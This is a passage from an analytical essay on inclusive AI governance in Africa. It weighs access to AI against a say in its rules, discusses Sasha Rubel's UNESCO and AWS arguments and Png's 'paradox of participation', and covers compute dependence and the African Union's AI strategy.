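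Outside money still pays for much of this. Canadian and British public funders support the Center's observatory. UNESCO lists readiness assessment projects funded by Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity. These projects cover 57 of the 70 or more countries where assessments were under way in late 2025, if no country is counted twice. African experts can change how an assessment is done and what it recommends, but they have less say over whether the next one is funded.

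A regional centre does not automatically strengthen the ministries it works with. An expert from Cape Town may understand Malawi's problems better than one from Paris, but Malawi's government still needs its own staff to act on the expert's report. The Kenya School of Government is more promising because it is a permanent state institution. Kenya will gain more than certificates from the UN project if the school keeps teaching AI policy with its own staff and budget after the project ends.

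## Access to AI and a say in its rules

Well-trained officials still need AI that their country can afford, and they may have had no part in writing the rules for it. People who call for "inclusive AI" can mean access to AI or a say in its rules. To use AI, people need a connection, a device, a tool that works in their language and a price they can pay. Having a say means helping to decide how companies build AI and how governments regulate it.

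People in a country may have cheap foreign AI while their government has no say in the rules. A nurse can ask a chatbot about a drug dose and a farmer can ask about a crop disease, and both are better off. But if the company drops the local language because too few people pay for it, the government has nowhere to object. Billions of people are in roughly this position, according to the paper *The prerequisite for AI global governance*, which argues that a few actors control AI while most of humanity has no meaningful part in decisions that affect them.

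A country with a seat in every negotiation but no compute could win a clause that lets governments inspect AI systems, but its regulator would have no machines to test them on. Namibia was close to this position in 2021, when it helped negotiate UNESCO's Recommendation although about half its people had no internet access.

Most people would probably rather live in a country with cheap AI than in one with a say in its rules, at least for now. Cai and Guan, two scholars of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, would agree up to a point. They write that inclusive governance rests on "not seats at the table but capability provision", meaning the ability to evaluate models, regulate what a country buys, build datasets and get computing power. They are right that adding a poor country to a list of signatories is easy, but a country without a say keeps its access only as long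 as someone else allows it. A government with a seat can also use it to bargain for computing power, whereas chatbot subscriptions won't get it into negotiations. A poor country could sensibly take access first, as long as it doesn't give up its chance of a say in return.

### Rubel's 2021 argument

Rubel argued for a say in spring 2021, when UNESCO and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, asked the public for ideas about blind spots in AI. She wrote that the world needs an AI ecosystem "as diverse and inclusive as the societies we aspire to create". In it, "everyone has a seat at the table" when people design policies and programmes. This was one sentence in an announcement, and she did not spell out the reasoning. It seems to go like this:

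1. AI should serve all people and the planet.
2. It will do so only if the people who build AI and write its rules are as diverse as the society they want.
3. So everyone needs a seat at the table.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is much more open to question. Design teams with nobody from Dakar on them made much of the technology that people there use every day, so diversity can't be strictly necessary for a product to do people good. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that developers are more likely to notice a harm if some of them, or some of the people they answer to, might suffer it. Someone from rural Senegal would have been quick to ask whether a farming tool trained on data from French-speaking towns would work in a village. This is still a good reason to include a wider range of people.

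One problem with this conclusion is that not everyone can sit at the table, so somebody has to represent the rest, and governments may do this badly. Another is that Rubel mentioned a seat only for policies and programmes, while the AI "ecosystem" also includes companies. A person could have a say in national AI policy but not in what a company in California decides to build.

Her statement does not mention Africa, though "everyone" obviously includes Africans.

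### The Mila project

Rubel led the project for UNESCO, and Benjamin Prud'homme and Catherine Régis led it for Mila. The call was open to academics, civil society, artists and innovators until 2 May 2021. Successful applicants had until 1 September to submit either a creative work or an article of 5,000 to 7,000 words in English or French. Contributors from outside academia could ask for up to $1,000 if they needed it.

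That comes to 14 to 20 cents a word for a full-length article. The payment would still have helped a campaigner in Kampala who could not afford to write for free. But a lecturer at a poorly funded African university could not ask for it, and someone who wrote only in Portuguese or Arabic could not submit an article at all.

The result was *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023), a book of 18 chapters. The cover lists three editors, Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi, but the imprint lists six, including "Sasha Rubel (2021)". The year presumably marks when her part ended. She left UNESCO a few weeks after the articles were due, so others probably did most of the editing.

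The contributors were less varied than the call had asked for. At least nine of the 18 chapters had lead authors who worked in the United States, Canada or Britain, including a member of the House of Lords who wrote about the Westminster parliament. Adji Bousso Dieng is Senegalese and founded a non-profit called The Africa I Know, but she was teaching at Princeton. Marie-Therese Png, who wrote the chapter on the Global South, was at Oxford. The introduction credits a second chapter on Global South voices to an author named Mbayo, but nobody of that name appears in the table of contents. The chapter may have been dropped late in production.

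The other nine chapters may have come from a wider range of places, and where an author is based does not determine what she knows about Africa. Still, this is a weak result for a project about including everyone. Few Africans may have applied, since an open call does little to recruit people, or the editors may have preferred established names.

Quebec's government helped pay for the book. At the Montreal launch, its representative at UNESCO said the project helped promote Quebec's expertise to UNESCO and its members, as Mila (2023) reported. That is a normal aim for a funder, but it has little to do with who was left out of discussions about AI's rules.

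### When a seat changes nothing

In her chapter, Png warns partly about projects like the one that published it. AI could add about $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and she expects the richest countries to get most of the gains while already disadvantaged people suffer much of the harm. Attempts to make AI governance inclusive have mostly not addressed this imbalance. She uses the term "paradox of participation" for a process that includes previously excluded people while the harm to them continues.

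Png explains how this can happen even when the organisers mean well. They tend to invite people from well-known institutions, hold the meeting in English and let powerful governments or companies set the agenda. Objecting to the agenda then seems rude, because diplomatic manners favour whoever is already in charge. Civil society groups often have to take part unpaid, while large companies can easily send staff. Opening a process to all "stakeholders" may therefore increase companies' influence.

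The agenda matters because people in the Global South have concerns that often get little attention at meetings in rich countries. Png's examples include AI data labelers who may go unpaid, mining minerals for hardware, and patents that make it expensive to adapt a technology to local conditions. Companies also test products where legal protections are weakest. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies.

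She considers inclusion successful only if it redistributes money, control of the agenda and the power to decide. She recommends that organisers find out what people in the Global South already argue about AI, agree formal roles with them, remove barriers to taking part and study the colonial history behind today's inequalities.

The chapter explains very well how a seat can turn out to be worthless, and an organiser could use it as a checklist. It is weaker on why anyone would give up power. Png concludes that today's governance institutions have no incentive to redistribute power, yet most of her recommendations need their cooperation. A more promising suggestion is that countries of the Global South work through bodies they already control, such as the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN.

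She does not assume that their governments speak for their people. In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission successfully challenged the government's digital identity system in court, arguing that it violated privacy and equality. If the ministry behind that system had represented Kenya in a negotiation on digital identity, these groups would still have had no say in it.

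### What she argues at AWS

Since joining AWS, Rubel has talked more about access. She told Deslandes in 2026 that she wants to "democratize access to AI" and get it to the people closest to real problems. Her example was her 96-year-old father, who used an AI chatbot to get his social security benefits and could not have done so through an ordinary website. She also said that shortages of skills and investment hold businesses back, as do complicated regulations in Europe.

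Her argument about skills and investment applies easily to Africa, where both are at least as scarce. Her argument about regulation is harder to apply there. At an AWS conference in Las Vegas in 2025, she compared today's AI rules with Britain's "red flag" law for early motor vehicles. According to ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites*, the law limited vehicles to 2 miles an hour in towns and required a crew of three, one of whom walked ahead with a red flag. Rubel thinks it badly damaged a young industry. She argues that regulators should worry about "missed use" as well as misuse, since a rule against every possible misuse would also deprive people of the benefits. She wants companies, academics, governments and civil society to develop risk-based rules together.

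"Missed use" is a useful idea that may matter more in Africa than in Europe. A clinic without a doctor loses more than a well-staffed hospital when a law or a high price keeps it from using a good diagnostic tool. The comparison with cars is less helpful. It shows that a law can be absurdly strict, but not that any particular AI law is. It also suggests that the main danger is too much regulation, but few of the African governments in UNESCO's survey reported legal protection against biased algorithms. Kenyan and Nigerian voters also needed more protection from Cambridge Analytica than they had.

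Rubel's argument was about Europe. She spoke of European competitiveness and the everyday life of Europeans, and her evidence was a survey for AWS in which 68% of organisations in the EU did not understand their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Applying her argument to Africa extends it beyond what she said.

She still wants civil society involved. But when Deslandes asked for her top priority for the coming year, she chose stronger ties between industry and policymakers. It was a short answer in a friendly interview and may not mean much, but it included fewer groups than she had described in 2021.

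On Africa itself, she told Deslandes that a big part of her UN work was in sub-Saharan Africa, on how responsible AI and social impact can go together. Accounts of her other appearances add almost nothing in her own words:

- In July 2020 Tunisia's industry ministry held a webinar on AI and economic recovery. ActuIA, a French AI news site, lists Rubel among the speakers without reporting what she said. Managers' *Le rôle de la recherche scientifique, maillon essentiel dans le développement de l'IA* (2020) reports only another speaker, Jelel Ezzine, who said that Tunisia had brilliant people but lacked specialists in ethics, governance and public policy.
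- AI for Good's *Views from the Summit* is a video interview with her from the UN's 2024 AI summit. The published description gives none of her answers.
- The 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, has a photograph of her at a round table. On the same page is the argument that helping to write technical standards can be a way to include the Global South. The ITU credits this to "participants" in general, so it would be wrong to attribute it to her.

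### Renting computers from foreign companies

A few large companies own much of the computing behind AI, so for many Africans access to AI means renting from one of them. At a conference in September 2025, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned that this could leave African countries without digital industries of their own and "dependent on external platforms, tools, and models" (South Centre, 2025).

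Marcos Neto (2025) of the UN Development Programme says in *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* that Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 2% of its data centre capacity, and that only 5% of African AI innovators have the compute they need. He was launching a programme to address the shortage and did not explain who counts as an innovator, so the 5% is best treated as a rough guide. According to Png, non-African companies own much of the infrastructure that Africa does have, including undersea cables and data centres.

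Dependence can build up without anyone choosing it. A ministry rents some computing for one project. Its staff learn that company's tools, the ministry's data accumulates on the company's servers, and each new service relies on the earlier ones. After five years, switching companies would mean rewriting software and retraining people. The company can then raise its price by a little less than the cost of switching and expect to keep the customer. A foreign government might also order the company to stop serving the country. Iran raised a similar complaint about sanctions when governments negotiated UNESCO's Recommendation.

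Even rich countries worry about relying on foreign technology. ITPro cites a survey in which 60% of British IT leaders wanted their government to cut its use of American cloud services, though Civo, the company behind the survey, sells cloud services itself.

Renting computing power spares users the cost of building their own data centres. A data centre needs reliable electricity, cooling, specialist staff and expensive chips that soon go out of date, all before anyone can use it. A researcher who maps floods may need hundreds of machines for three days and none for the rest of the month.

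Amazon's *How open data is supporting more sustainable development in Africa* describes how one of the company's programmes helps a project called DE Africa store and process over five petabytes of satellite data in the cloud. African institutions use such data to map flood risk in Nigeria and monitor farming in Kenya, and more than 50 ministries have benefited from the project's tools and training. Amazon is advertising its own service here, and "benefited" could mean as little as one workshop. Still, hardly any of those ministries would have built a data centre to hold that much data.

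Local ownership would not end dependence on foreign companies either. Cassava Technologies plans what it calls Africa's first "AI factory", a data centre for AI, and will give several non-profits access to computing power, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2025). The equipment will come from NVIDIA, an American company. Local ownership is still better than relying on a foreign cloud, because installed machines keep running if their maker raises prices.

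For most African users, renting is the better choice today. The South Centre's warning applies most strongly to services a state can't do without, such as tax, health records and the population register. A government should be able to run those somewhere else if it has to. As a cheap safeguard, Cai and Guan suggest adding clauses to agreements with foreign partners to keep a country from getting locked in. But a small ministry has little power to demand such a clause from a company the size of Amazon.

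Rubel's case for wider access and lighter rules leaves out ownership and the cost of leaving a provider, and AWS's commercial interest is a reason to look for such omissions. She may have addressed both elsewhere. The Berlin event AIDAQ lists her on a panel about large cloud companies and sovereignty, but the listing gives none of her views, so the reply about renting is a general one and not something she is on record as saying. Her case for access is strong for a ministry that would otherwise have no computing at all, but it does not answer the South Centre's point about what happens ten years later.

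### The African Union's own strategy

In 2024 the African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy, with technical support from UNESCO. Rubel was once UNESCO's liaison with the African Union, but she had left the organization nearly three years earlier, and nothing links her to the strategy.

During the talks on UNESCO's Recommendation, African governments relied on an informal working group to find common positions. Now that they have their own strategy, their negotiators can start from an agreed text, and ministries drafting national policy can use it instead of starting with one from Paris or Brussels. The South Centre places the strategy alongside the African Union's framework on data policy and the digital trade rules of Africa's free trade area. It warns that these need to be consistent with one another and with national strategies. If one country required health data to stay within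 its borders while the trade rules assumed that it could cross them, a Ghanaian start-up might not be able to serve patients there.

UNESCO's help raises the familiar worry about outside frameworks. According to CoinGeek's *UNESCO pushes AI for development in Africa*, Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, said in 2025 that it wanted to "spur endogenous momentum in Africa". A Paris-based organisation is an odd source of momentum that is supposed to come from within. But advisers can shape a draft without deciding what goes into it, and African states adopted this one. That gives them more control than they have over a UNESCO text, which they negotiate with every other region.

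The strategy cannot supply compute, and in September 2025 governments were still exploring the idea of an "AI for Africa Fund". African states might achieve more at first by bargaining together for better terms of access. The South Centre recommends common standards and coordinated policy. If dozens of African governments demanded the same exit clause in their cloud contracts, a company would find it much harder to refuse.

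Countries of the Global South have also begun to set the agenda of major international meetings. The first four AI summits took place in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and India's was the first in the Global South. It focused on the digital divide and fairer access to AI, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). By Png's standard, that is a real shift in who sets the agenda, though setting one summit's agenda does not change where data centres are located.
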